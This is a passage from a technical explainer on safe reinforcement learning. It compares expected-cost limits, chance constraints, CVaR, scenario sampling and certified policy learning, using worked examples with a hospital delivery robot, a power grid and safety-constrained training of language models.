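An agent may also break the limit many times while it learns. For several earlier algorithms, the proven bound on the total excess cost over K runs grows with the square root of K. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that avoids this excess if the agent starts with one policy known to be safe. The agent uses that policy until it has enough data. It then overestimates costs when deciding which policies are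 allowed and overestimates rewards when choosing among them. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it uses keeps its expected cost within the limit.

The confidence level 1 − δ measures how sure the agent can be that it respects the limit, which itself still allows some accidents. The bound on lost reward is inversely proportional to the safety margin, the gap between the limit and the cost of the known safe policy. If the robot starts with Park and has a limit of 0.0000025, the gap is 0.0000015, which multiplies the bound by about 670,000. If the agent knows only that a safe policy exists, Liu and colleagues' method can still keep the total excess below a fixed amount, however many runs there are.

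### What an average leaves out

A limit on expected cost does not distinguish between a small, certain cost and a rare, large one with the same average. With a limit of 0.1, the agent may incur a cost of 0.1 on every run, or a 1% chance of a cost of 10 and no cost otherwise, since both average 0.1. If 0.1 represents a scratched wall and 10 represents a broken hip, most hospitals would not consider the two policies equally acceptable.

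If costs are never negative, a limit on expected cost gives some protection against large costs. By Markov's inequality, if the expected cost is at most 0.1, the probability of a cost of 10 or more is at most 1%. The protection is weaker for moderate costs, since a cost of 0.2 or more could still occur in half of all runs.

Expected cost equals the probability of a violation if a violation costs 1, nothing else has a cost, each run counts at most one violation, and costs are not discounted. The robot can have at most one collision per trip if a collision ends the trip. Under these conditions, a limit on the robot's expected cost per trip also limits its probability of a collision, averaged over any random choices it makes.

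If a run can include several violations, their expected number can be higher than the probability of at least one. For example, a robot with a 1% chance of colliding ten times and no collisions otherwise has an expected 0.1 collisions. Discounting lowers the expected total. With γ = 0.99, a collision after 100 steps counts as only 0.37 of a collision, so a robot's expected number of collisions can exceed the limit while the discounted number stays within it.

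### Helpfulness under a harmlessness budget

Developers have used limits on expected cost to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses with high predicted rewards. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. From these judgments, a reward model learns to score helpfulness and a cost model learns to score harm.

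*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that the cost model learns from labels of which of two responses is safer and labels of whether each response is safe. The second kind of label pushes the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) accordingly defines a response as safe if and only if its cost is at most zero.

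*Safe RLHF* first states its goal as a cost of at most 0 for every response to every prompt. To make the problem solvable, it then limits only the expected cost. This requirement is much weaker because costs here can be negative. Nine responses with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of 9, so a model that gives one seriously harmful response in ten can still meet a limit of 0. Markov's inequality also no longer applies, because it requires nonnegative costs.

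A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit during training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle more than text, estimates the expected cost from a moving average of the cost model's recent scores. It updates the multiplier by

ln λ ← ln λ + α λ J_c,

where α is a learning rate. Training also divides both parts of the objective by 1 + λ. With λ = 4, for example, harmlessness has 80% of the weight and helpfulness 20%.

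*BeaverTails* (2023) applied the method to the language model Alpaca-7B and tested it with prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. The distribution of costs moved downwards after training, which suggests that the method reduced harm overall. However, the costs were estimated by the cost model, and a lower distribution can still include some very harmful responses.

Harmlessness has priority in one sense. If training works perfectly, no gain in helpfulness can justify going over the budget for average cost. Within the budget, however, the model trades individual responses against each other at a price. Li and colleagues give a formula for the best policy at a given multiplier. With a single cost C and reward R, the probability of a response y to a prompt x is proportional to

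π_ref(y | x) × exp[ (R(x, y) − λ C(x, y)) / β ],

where π_ref is the model before this stage of training and β controls how far the new model may move away from it. Let λ be 2. A harmful response with a helpfulness of 6 and a cost of 1 has a combined score of 4, and so does a safe response with a helpfulness of 2 and a cost of −1. If the original model was equally likely to give either response, so is the new one. The formula also never reduces a probability to zero, so the new model can still give any response that the original could.

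Later methods change different parts of this design. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that *Safe RLHF* doesn't formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and aims to provide that guarantee. Such a guarantee raises the confidence level without tightening the limit on expected cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty for violating the constraint, which makes the trade-off between reward and violations explicit from the start.

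*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost when the model generates a response. It also describes another 2026 method, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. If RAD uses the standard definition of dominance, the trained model must be no more likely than the model it is compared with to exceed any given cost. A large number of very safe responses could then no longer make up for a few very harmful ones.

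## Chance constraints: a cap on the probability of violation

A chance constraint limits how often violations occur, so harmless outcomes cannot offset harmful ones as they can under a limit on average cost.

### The general form

A chance-constrained program contains a decision x, which the planner controls, and random factors ξ, which the planner does not. A function g(x, ξ) describes the requirement. It is at most 0 if the requirement holds and above 0 if it fails. If f(x) is the expected value of the lower objective, the problem is to

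maximise f(x) subject to P( g(x, ξ) > 0 ) ≤ δ,

where δ is the violation level. For the delivery robot, x is the mode, ξ is everything that might happen in the corridor, and f(x) is the delivery value.

*Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) describes such constraints as a compromise, because enforcing a requirement for every possible ξ could be too costly or even impossible. It is impossible for the robot, since none of its modes has a collision probability of 0.

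Financial analysts express the same condition using value-at-risk. The value-at-risk of g at level 1 − δ is the smallest number that g stays at or below with probability at least 1 − δ. Geng and Xie (2019) point out in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* that a chance constraint on a single requirement is equivalent to a value-at-risk of at most 0.

### The delivery robot under a cap

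| Violation level δ | Modes that meet the cap | Best single mode |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.000001 | None | None |
| 0.000001 to just under 0.000002 | Park | Park |
| 0.000002 to just under 0.0001 | Park, Slow | Slow |
| 0.0001 to just under 0.01 | Park, Slow, Normal | Normal |
| 0.01 or more | All four | Fast |

With δ = 0.001, the robot chooses Normal and delivers 100 units per trip. Safety no longer makes deliveries irrelevant to the choice, and adding the locked cupboard would not change it. In the crowded ward, however, every mode has a collision probability above 0.01. A thresholded order would choose Park there, but the chance-constrained program has no solution, so the designer needs a separate rule for that case.

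Normal's collision probability is only a tenth of the cap. If the robot may choose its mode at random, it can use Fast on an average of one trip in eleven. Its overall collision probability is then (10 × 0.0001 + 0.01) / 11 = 0.001, exactly the cap, and its average delivery value rises from 100 to about 100.9.

*Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) proves that a planner with K constraints never needs to mix more than K + 1 plans, so two modes are enough for the robot, which has one constraint.

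As in Space Traders, the two plans in the mixture score equally at a certain price per violation, here about 1,010 per collision.

As with slack, the mixture meets the cap only on average, and a trip in Fast mode has ten times the permitted risk. A hospital that wants every trip to meet the cap must use only Normal mode.

All of this assumes that the probabilities are right. If they may be wrong, the planner can use an ambiguous chance constraint, which must hold for every distribution in a given set. Nemirovski and Shapiro show that for some sets, lowering δ is enough. Suppose the hospital believes that no event is more than ten times as likely in its corridors as in its simulator. It can then keep the real collision probability at or below 0.001 by capping the simulated probability at 0.0001. Normal just meets that cap, so the hospital cannot also allow Fast.

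### Several requirements and many steps

Suppose the robot must avoid collisions, keep vaccines cold and return before its battery runs out. The hospital can set an individual chance constraint for each requirement, with its own cap on the probability of violation. Or it can set a joint chance constraint, which caps the probability that the robot violates at least one of the three.

Individual caps only partly determine the overall risk. If each of the three requirements fails on 1% of trips, the share of trips with at least one failure can range from 1%, if the failures always coincide, to 3%, if they never do. A joint cap limits this share directly, but it is usually harder to compute.

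A planner can always rewrite a joint constraint as a constraint on one function, the largest of g₁, g₂ and g₃, since the largest is above 0 exactly when at least one of them is. Geng and Xie warn that this can destroy useful structure in the original functions. For example, the largest of three linear functions is generally not linear.

The same choice arises over time, between a cap for each step and a cap for the whole run. If the hospital caps the collision probability at 0.001 for each step, a trip of 100 steps with independent risks could have a collision probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A cap for the whole run limits the probability of a violation at one or more steps, so it is a joint constraint over the steps. Ono and colleagues use this form to limit the probability that a vehicle leaves the safe states during its planning period.

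A cap per run, like slack over a whole run, lets the robot take its allowed risk where it gains most, for example on the lift. But the cap covers only one run, and risk still accumulates over many runs.

Some problems combine the two kinds of constraint. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, each type of cost has its own budget and its own cap on the probability of exceeding it, but each budget covers the whole run.

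### Why the feasible set is generally not convex

The feasible set is the set of decisions that meet the constraint. It is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. Convexity makes optimisation much easier. If the objective is linear, for example, a decision in a convex set that no small change can improve is the best one overall. In a non-convex set, a search can get stuck at a decision that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

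A chance constraint can make the feasible set non-convex even if the requirement is simple. Suppose a robot, treated as a point, must choose its distance from the left wall of a three-metre-wide corridor before it sets off. On 8% of trips, a bed blocks the left two metres, and on a different 8%, a bed blocks the right two metres. For each bed, the acceptable positions form a single strip, which is convex. If the probability of hitting a bed is capped at 10%, the robot may drive in the left metre or the right metre, where the probability is 8%, but not in the middle metre, where it is 16%. The feasible set therefore consists of two separate strips and is not convex.

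With more random factors, the feasible set can break into far more pieces, because the planner is in effect choosing which unlikely events to leave unprotected. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2019) call chance constraints "highly non-convex" even when the requirement is convex for every realisation of the disturbance. Geng and Xie report that the general problem is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee a solution within a constant factor of the best.

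For some requirements, however, the feasible set is convex if the random factors have a log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution on a box. The planner must also be able to compute the violation probability. Nemirovski and Shapiro give a case with uniformly distributed coefficients in which the set is convex but no efficient method can compute the probability accurately unless P = NP. They call the combination of a convex set and a computable probability a "rare commodity".

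### A margin for Gaussian noise

The easiest case is a linear requirement with Gaussian noise. Suppose the robot passes a bed with a steering error that follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It touches the bed if the error towards the bed exceeds the planned clearance. To keep the probability of this at or below δ, it must plan for

clearance ≥ z × σ,

where z is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian error exceeds with probability δ. The plan then contains a fixed safety margin and no random terms.

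The table gives the margin for σ = 5 centimetres. Its last column shows the actual risk at the same clearance if the errors instead follow a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation but more frequent extreme errors.

| Violation level | z | Clearance | Risk with Laplace errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 8.2 cm | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 15.5 cm | 0.63% |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 23.8 cm | 0.06% |

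If the errors are Gaussian, less than three times the clearance makes a collision 50,000 times less likely. The choice of distribution hardly matters when the cap is 5%, but when the cap is one in a million, the Laplace errors cause about 600 times as many collisions as the hospital allowed.

The noise can also grow with the decision, for example if steering errors increase with speed. If the coefficients are jointly Gaussian and δ is at most one half, the result is a second-order cone program, a convex problem that standard software solves quickly. Geng and Xie suggest that this may be the only type of chance-constrained program that is easy to solve.

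### Splitting the allowance

For a joint constraint, planners can use Boole's inequality: the probability of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the individual failure probabilities. If the m requirements have individual caps δ₁, δ₂, …, δₘ on their probabilities of violation, and these add up to at most δ, the joint cap holds whether or not the failures are related. The simplest choice is to give each requirement a cap of δ/m.

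Suppose the robot passes ten beds on each trip, and the hospital allows a 0.1% chance of touching any of them. An equal split gives each bed 0.01%, which raises z from 3.09 to 3.72 and the clearance from 15.5 to 18.6 centimetres.

How much of the allowance goes unused depends on how the errors are related. If they are independent, the chance of touching at least one bed is 0.09996%, almost the full allowance. If a misaligned sensor causes the same error at every bed, the robot touches either all of them or none, so the chance is only 0.01% and the robot has kept a wider margin than it needed.

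An unequal split may be better. If one of the beds stands in a narrow doorway, the hospital could allow a 0.091% chance of violation there and 0.001% at each of the others. The required clearance then falls to 15.6 centimetres in the doorway and rises to 21.3 centimetres at the other beds. Nemirovski and Shapiro left open how best to split the probability. Letting the optimiser choose the shares along with the decision makes their approximation non-convex.

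### Conditional value-at-risk

Where the noise isn't Gaussian, planners often replace the chance constraint with a stricter one that is convex. A violation probability is the average of a step function, which is 1 if g is above 0 and 0 otherwise. This sudden jump is not convex. Nemirovski and Shapiro replace it with a convex function that never falls below it. If the average of the new function is at most δ, so is the violation probability. Apart from its scale, the tightest function of this kind is

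max(0, 1 + g/t),

where the optimiser chooses the positive number t along with the decision.

The resulting constraint requires the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average of g over the worst δ share of outcomes, to be at most 0. The value-at-risk is the smallest value of g in that share, so it can't be higher than the average, and any decision that meets the CVaR constraint also meets the chance constraint. If g is convex in x for every ξ, the CVaR constraint is convex too.

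CVaR depends on the size of violations as well as their frequency. Let g be the robot's overlap with a bed in centimetres, with negative values for clearance, and let δ be 1%. Suppose that in the worst 1% of trips, the robot overlaps the bed by 2 centimetres half the time and clears it by 1 centimetre the other half. The violation probability is 0.5%, which meets the cap. But the average of g over those trips is 0.5, so the plan fails the CVaR constraint. If the overlaps were half a centimetre, the average would be −0.25 and the plan would pass.

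This is useful when larger violations do more harm, but it works badly for a yes-or-no event. Suppose g is 1 for a collision and 0 for a safe trip. Every mode has some collisions in its worst 0.1% of trips, and g is never negative, so nothing offsets them. The average of g over those trips is therefore above 0 for every mode, even Park, and no mode is feasible.

If a safe trip scores −1 instead, a mode passes if its collision probability is at most half of δ. If a collision also scores 9, the limit is a tenth of δ. The effective cap therefore depends on how the designer scores a collision, much as the weighted sum depended on the penalty.

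CVaR can also be hard to calculate. The Bernstein approximation replaces the step with an exponential function, e^(g/t). When g is a sum of independent random terms, the average of the exponential is the product of the averages for each term, so the planner can compute them separately. However, the resulting constraint is stricter than the CVaR version, as *A Sigmoidal Approximation for Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Programs* (2020) explains. Researchers are still trying to make the CVaR version itself less strict, as in *Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming* (2026).

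### The scenario method

*Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) introduced the scenario method, which does not need a formula for the distribution. The planner draws N random scenarios from a simulator or past data and finds the best decision that satisfies the requirement in all of them.

Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a sufficient number of scenarios:

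N ≥ (2/δ) × ( ln(1/β) + d ),

where d is the number of variables in the decision. With confidence 1 − β, the resulting decision then has a violation probability of at most δ. The confidence level allows for an unlucky sample that misses the dangerous scenarios. For δ = 0.01, β = 0.000001 and d = 10, the formula gives about 4,760 scenarios.

Raising the confidence requires few extra scenarios, because β appears only inside a logarithm. Reducing β to one in a trillion raises the number to about 7,530. Reducing δ has a much larger effect, and a cap of one in a million would require about 48 million scenarios.

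The guarantee holds because at most d scenarios determine the solution of a convex problem with d variables. Removing any of the others would not change the solution, so they act as independent tests of it. A solution with a violation probability above δ would be unlikely to pass thousands of these tests. Campi and Garatti's *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* gives the exact probability of this happening for the least favourable problems. For δ = 0.01, β = 0.00001 and d = 10, their result requires 2,942 scenarios, compared with about 4,300 from the simple formula.

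*Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) points out that the method also covers joint constraints without splitting δ. The planner enforces every requirement in every scenario, and the decisions that satisfy several convex requirements still form a convex set.

But enforcing every scenario can rule out decisions that meet the cap. In the corridor with the beds, a large sample will almost certainly include a bed on each side, and no position avoids both. The scenario problem then has no solution, although driving near either wall would meet the 10% cap. Sample average approximation avoids this by letting the solver ignore a set share of the scenarios. It needs a yes-or-no variable for each scenario, which makes the problem much harder to solve when the sample is large.

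A similar problem arises with the delivery robot. Suppose the hospital simulates each mode and rejects any that has even one collision. With about 15,200 trips per mode, it can be 99.9999% confident of rejecting every mode with a collision probability above 0.001. However, Normal would pass only about 22% of the time, so the robot would usually have to use Slow. With 50,000 trips per mode, the hospital could accept up to 15 collisions with the same confidence, and Normal would almost always pass.

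### How strict the substitutes are in practice

Nemirovski and Shapiro compared the Bernstein and scenario methods on an invented portfolio of cash and 64 risky assets. The investor wants the highest profit target that the portfolio has at most a 5% chance of missing. The table shows the target each method found and how often the portfolio missed it in 10,000 simulations.

| Method | Profit target | Estimated risk of missing it |
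|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | 5.86% | 0.2% |
| Bernstein, tuned | 6.89% | 4.3% |
| Scenario | 5.57% | 0.1% |
| Scenario, tuned | 6.74% | 4.0% |

Without tuning, both methods used only a small part of the 5% allowance. The researchers tuned the Bernstein method by entering a violation level of 30% instead of 5%, and the scenario method by cutting the number of scenarios from 14,684 to 550. They used simulation to check that the real risk was still below 5%. They estimated that no portfolio could achieve a target above 7.99%. An investor who accepted no risk of missing the target would hold only cash and earn nothing.

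Tuning is practical only if simulations can measure the risk. For a cap of 0.1%, the researchers found that it takes over 100,000 simulations to confirm, with 99.99% reliability, that a portfolio with a risk of 0.09% meets the cap. A cap of one in a million would require well over 100 million simulations.

The scenario method also requires a lot of computation at such levels. For the same portfolio and a cap of 0.1%, the formula available in 2006 required 1,259,771 scenarios, and the later one still requires about 150,000. The size of the Bernstein problem does not depend on the cap, and solving it without tuning gave a target of 4.45%. But the Bernstein method needs independent random factors with known distributions, whereas the scenario method needs only a way to sample them.

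## Learning policies that keep a probability cap

A cap on a robot's collision probability covers all the decisions in a trip together, and the robot often has to learn the relevant probabilities from experience. Researchers either give the policy a record of the safety cost so far or replace the probability with an expected cost, which is easier to learn.

### Why the policy needs memory

Suppose the hospital tolerates one scraped door frame per trip and caps the probability of two or more at 0.5%. The robot passes three junctions, each with a shortcut on which it scrapes a frame 5% of the time. If it always takes all three, it scrapes at least two frames on 0.725% of trips, which breaks the cap. A robot that chooses its route from its location alone, without randomising, can therefore take at most two.

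A robot that remembers its scrapes can take every shortcut until the first scrape and none afterwards. It then never scrapes two frames, and it uses 2.85 shortcuts per trip on average. Its best action at the third junction depends on what happened at the first two, but it only needs to track its location and how many more scrapes it is allowed.

A chance constraint on a total cost works the same way. The agent starts each run with a safety budget, subtracts the cost of each step, and treats the remainder as part of the state. As with thresholds, it also needs the time step if the costs are discounted. For a given policy, let q(s, b, h) be the probability that the agent overspends its budget, starting from state s with budget b at step h. These probabilities satisfy a Bellman equation:

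q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′, b − w, h + 1).

The sum is over the possible next states s′, a is the action the policy picks, and w is the cost of the step. The value is 1 once the budget falls below zero, and 0 if the run ends before then.

For a robot that takes every shortcut still ahead of it, the probabilities are:

| Shortcuts ahead | One scrape still allowed | No scrape allowed |
|---|---|---|
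| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 0.725% | 14.3% |

Each entry follows from the row above it. With three shortcuts ahead and one scrape allowed, the robot has a 5% chance of moving to the 9.75% entry and a 95% chance of moving to the 0.25% entry, so the entry is 0.05 × 9.75% + 0.95 × 0.25% = 0.725%.

The larger state also lets a designer write the chance constraint as a limit on expected cost. If the agent incurs a cost of 1 when it first exceeds its budget and 0 otherwise, its expected cost is the probability of a violation. A designer who knows the transition probabilities and lets the policy randomise can then use the linear program for constrained MDPs. This program can become very large because it has to cover every combination of state, budget and time.

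### Bellman distributional certificates

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities usually has far too many candidate policies to test each one separately. The method in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* instead computes upper bounds on q, called certificates, that hold for all the policies at once.

The method first makes the table of probabilities finite. In one test, the discount factor γ is 0.85, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the discounted total should stay within 0.30. Costs after step 48 can add at most 0.005, so the agent sets aside that amount and ignores them. It divides the remaining 0.295 into units of 0.0015 and rounds down, which leaves 196 units. It rounds each discounted cost up to a whole unit, so a cost of 0.1 on the fourth step, discounted to 0.0614, uses 41 units. Because all the rounding is cautious, the table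 may overstate the probability of a violation but never understates it.

The agent then draws n sample transitions for each pair of state and action, using a simulator that can start from any state. For each pair, it considers every distribution p that satisfies

KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ κ,

where p̂ is the distribution of the samples. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly p explains them, and κ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. In the pessimistic update, the agent fills in the Bellman equation with whichever of these distributions gives the highest q.

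Suppose the robot tries each shortcut 1,000 times in a simulator and scrapes a frame 50 times. At 95% confidence, the set includes scrape rates up to about 9%. At that rate, a robot that took all three shortcuts would break the requirement on about 2.3% of trips. The certificate is therefore 2.3%, although the true rate of breaking the requirement is 0.725%. Even if the robot had never scraped a frame in 1,000 tries, the agent would have to allow for a scrape rate of about 1.2%.

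With probability at least 1 − ζ, every set contains the true distribution, and then every policy whose certificate is at most δ meets the real cap. The agent can pick the best certified policy and rely on its certificate without collecting new data. Separate tests would not allow this, because the policy that looks best may have done well in its test by chance.

### The cost of a narrow margin

Since a certificate is usually too high, the agent can recognise a policy as safe only if its true risk is some way below the cap. Let ρ be this margin, and let ε be the reward the agent is willing to lose compared with the best policy that has the margin. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of samples that suffices is

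|S| |A| × [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The first term is the usual cost of learning which policy earns the most. The second is the cost of certifying safety, and it quadruples whenever the margin halves. The researchers also prove that no method can do better on the hardest problems, again apart from constants and logarithms. Both results assume a fixed limit on how many different states can follow any one action.

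With a cap of 0.001, the delivery robot's Normal mode has a margin of 0.0009, so 1/ρ² is about 1.2 million. With a cap of 0.0000025, Slow mode has a margin of 0.0000005, so 1/ρ² is 4 trillion. The 4 trillion figure is too pessimistic, because the hard problems in the proof have a violation probability of about 22%, and rarer events are less noisy to count. If the robot counted collisions in Slow mode, the margin would equal two standard errors after about 32 million trips.

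The bounds apply to the number of samples, not computing time. The researchers assume a planner, or oracle, that can find a nearly optimal policy among those with acceptable certificates. The agent can use the Bellman equation to evaluate a given policy, but it cannot choose the best action for each table entry separately because, as in Space Traders, the risk it can take on one path depends on how much of the cap it uses on the others.

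Exact planning is NP-hard for policies that don't randomise, even when transitions are known and deterministic. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. An agent passes the items one by one, and each item it takes adds the item's value to its reward and the item's weight to its safety cost. If the safety budget equals the weight limit, the best policy within the budget takes the items that solve the knapsack problem.

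### Tests on a small example and a power grid

In both tests of the certificates, the researchers avoided this difficulty by checking every policy on a short list.

Their synthetic problem has eight decision states, each with a safe and a risky action, so there are 256 policies. The safe action earns 0.45 and has a 0.2% chance of leading to a bad state. The risky action earns 0.72 to 0.87 and has a 1.4% to 4% chance of leading there. A visit to the bad state adds 1 to a total, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, and the probability that this total exceeds 0.5 must be at most 13%. Because of the discounting, a visit at step 14 or later adds less than 0.5, so it doesn't count as a violation.

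With 1,000 samples per state and action, the method certified no policy. With 2,000, it returned a policy in 30 of 150 trials, and with 5,000 or more it always did. Every policy it returned met the cap. With 8 million samples, the average reward was 4.400, compared with 4.404 for the best policy that meets the cap.

The researchers compared this with a limit on expected cost, set low enough that Markov's inequality guarantees the same cap. That method reached only 3.908 with the same 8 million samples. The limit excluded many policies that met the cap, because a policy can have a fairly high average cost and still seldom exceed the budget.

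The other test uses the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard model of a small electricity grid. The agent charges and discharges a battery, and the safety cost measures how badly the power lines are overloaded. The probability that the discounted total of this cost exceeds 0.30 must be at most 15%. The researchers considered 145 policies, most of which charge or discharge the battery when its level and the demand for power pass set thresholds.

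With 1,500 samples for each of the 880 state-action pairs, the method found a policy in 59 of 60 trials, but it was a cautious one with a reward of 4.452. With 5,000 samples, it found the best policy in all 60 trials, with a reward of 4.464. The expected-cost method found no policy with 10,000 samples, and even with a million its reward was 4.455. That is about 0.2% below the best policy, compared with a loss of 11% in the synthetic problem, so the benefit of working with the probability itself depends heavily on the task.

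The researchers also trained a randomised policy on the synthetic problem without a model of the transitions, using 168 million simulated runs. They then tested one of the policies from training on 602,267 new runs. Its estimated violation probability was 12.62%, or 12.79% with an error margin added, just under the cap. It earned 4.295, less than the best fixed policy (4.404) and a randomised policy the researchers found by numerical search (4.510). The theory for this method guarantees only that training approaches a point where small changes to the policy no longer help.

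### Ranked constraints with a cap on each

In *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Giuseppi and Pietrabissa (2020) combine lexicographic priorities with chance constraints. They rank the constraints above the ordinary objective and cap the probability of violating each one. For the delivery robot, the first constraint could be to avoid collisions and the second to keep the vaccines at a safe temperature, with delivery time as the ordinary objective.

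The agent chooses actions by thresholded lexicographic ordering applied to costs. In each state, it keeps the actions whose estimated collision cost is at most K₁. Among those, it keeps the actions whose vaccine cost is at most K₂, then picks the one with the shortest delivery time. If no action meets a cap, the agent minimises that cost instead.

The agent trains a separate neural network for each constraint and one for the ordinary objective. The designer has no weights to tune and can change a cap later without retraining. With a Lagrange multiplier, changing a cap would normally require retraining.

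The caps apply to expected discounted costs, although Giuseppi and Pietrabissa call them chance constraints. To get the limit on the discounted total, they divide the desired probability by 1 − γ. If each step in violation costs 1, a desired probability of 1% with γ = 0.99 gives a limit of 1. An agent with an independent 1% chance of a violation at every step just meets this limit, yet has a 63% chance of at least one violation over 100 steps. The method therefore limits roughly the share of time in violation, and capping the chance of any violation during a run would require a much stricter limit.

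Training the networks separately can also lead the agent to exceed the limit. Each network learns the lowest cost that the agent can achieve after an action, which is the cost if the agent pursues only that objective from then on. Suppose a trip has 100 stretches of corridor and the limit is 0.00002 expected collisions. Driving fast on a stretch adds 0.00001, and driving slowly adds nothing. On each stretch, the collision network's estimate for driving fast is 0.00001, because the estimate assumes slow driving afterwards. This is below the limit, so the robot drives fast on every stretch, and the total reaches 0.001, fifty times the limit.

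Giuseppi and Pietrabissa call their approach conservative because it applies the limit in every state, whereas an ordinary constrained MDP applies it on average over the starting states. The approach is conservative if its estimates are for the policy the agent follows. Networks trained on one objective at a time don't estimate results for that policy, so the agent can exceed the limit even if every network is perfectly accurate for its own objective.

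### Humanoid and flying robots

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a humanoid robot and a small drone to limit the share of episodes with a safety violation. Their theory covers the probability of a violation directly, but learning tended to stall when they used that probability in training, possibly because a single safe-or-unsafe signal per episode gives the agent little to learn from. They therefore trained with a cumulative cost instead.

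The expected number of unsafe steps in an episode is never lower than the probability of at least one, so a policy that keeps the expected number at or below δ also keeps the probability of a violation at or below δ. A policy can, however, meet the cap on probability and still exceed δ unsafe steps on average. A humanoid episode lasts ten seconds, with 50 decisions a second. If the robot leaves the safe region in 1% of episodes and stays out for half a second (25 steps) each time, it averages 0.25 unsafe steps per episode. It easily meets a 10% cap on the probability of a violation but fails the same cap on the expected number, which allows only 0.1 unsafe steps per episode.

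Discounting weakens this link, but Mestres and colleagues used it because it worked better in practice, and they derive the guarantee that remains. For an episode of 500 steps and a cap of 10%, their formula guarantees a violation probability of at most about 13% if the discount factor γ is 0.999. If γ is 0.99, the bound is above 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

At each update, the learner changes the policy's parameters in a direction ξ. It chooses the ξ closest to the one that would most improve the task, subject to

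αV + ∇V · ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0.

Here V is the expected safety cost minus its limit, and α and β are positive constants. When V is well below zero, the learner can give up some safety to improve task performance. When V is 0, any change must reduce the cost by enough to cover the last term. That term accounts for curvature, which the projection in *LPPG-RL* leaves out. With exact gradients and small enough steps, a safe policy therefore stays safe.

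The humanoid, a Unitree G1, learned to walk, squat and crawl in simulation. When squatting, for example, it had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground. In all three tasks, it broke the safety limits much less often with the new method than with ordinary PPO, a standard learning algorithm. For squatting, the new method was also safer than two established methods for constrained learning. PPO with a safety penalty did about as well, but only when the penalty was suitable, and Mestres and colleagues found no way to tell in advance which penalty would work.

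They transferred the policies to the real robots without further training. The humanoid carried out its movements, and the drone, a Crazyflie, avoided moving obstacles while flying to its targets. These tests show that the policies work outside the simulator, but confirming the drone's 5% cap at 95% confidence would take 59 flights in a row without a violation. The researchers also acknowledge that their experiments didn't meet some of the assumptions behind their theorems, including the required number of runs per update.

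### Three different probabilities

A statement that a system is "safe with 99% probability" could refer to any of three things.

| Probability | Event |
|---|---|
| Violation per run | The finished policy breaks the requirement on a given run |
| Certificate error | The method approves a policy that doesn't meet the cap |
| Violation during training | A policy that the agent uses while learning doesn't meet the cap |

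Papers often use the same letter for different quantities. In the work on Bellman certificates, δ is the violation level and ζ is the probability of a certificate error, while in high-confidence safe RLHF, δ is the probability of an error.

A certificate error affects every run of the finished system. Suppose a hospital buys a robot certified to collide on at most one trip in a million, and the certificate has a 5% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the robot could collide on any share of its trips. Until the hospital knows whether the certificate is right, it can only be sure that the chance of a collision on the first trip is at most about 5%, which is far above the cap.

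The number of runs needed grows fairly slowly as this error shrinks. In the researchers' test of their randomised policy on new runs, cutting ζ from 5% to one in 20 million takes less than five times as many runs, while halving the margin ρ takes four times as many.

A Bellman certificate covers only the policy that the method returns, so training needs its own guarantee. In the synthetic problem, sampling the riskiest action 8 million times leads to about 320,000 visits to the bad state. Mestres and colleagues cover training by showing that all the policies from K updates stay close to the limit with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, where δ̄ is the allowed chance of error per update. With K = 1,000 and δ̄ = 0.0001, this probability is at least 90%. But a policy that meets a 10% cap could still cause 100,000 violations in a million training episodes, so the guarantee is mainly useful for learning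 in a simulator.

### A confidence guarantee for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* limits the certificate error for language models. The researchers divide the prompts into two sets and use the first to train a candidate model for helpfulness. During training, they add a multiple of the standard deviation to the average harm score to make the candidate more likely to pass the later test. They then generate the candidate's responses to the second set and calculate an upper confidence bound on the average harm score. They accept the model if the bound is at or below the limit.

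With δ = 0.1, the method should have at most a 10% chance of accepting a model that breaks the limit. In 30 trials with a small model, it never accepted one that did, which is just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%. In another test, the researchers tried five limits, from 0 down to −12, once each. The new method met all five, while *Safe RLHF* missed the two strictest.

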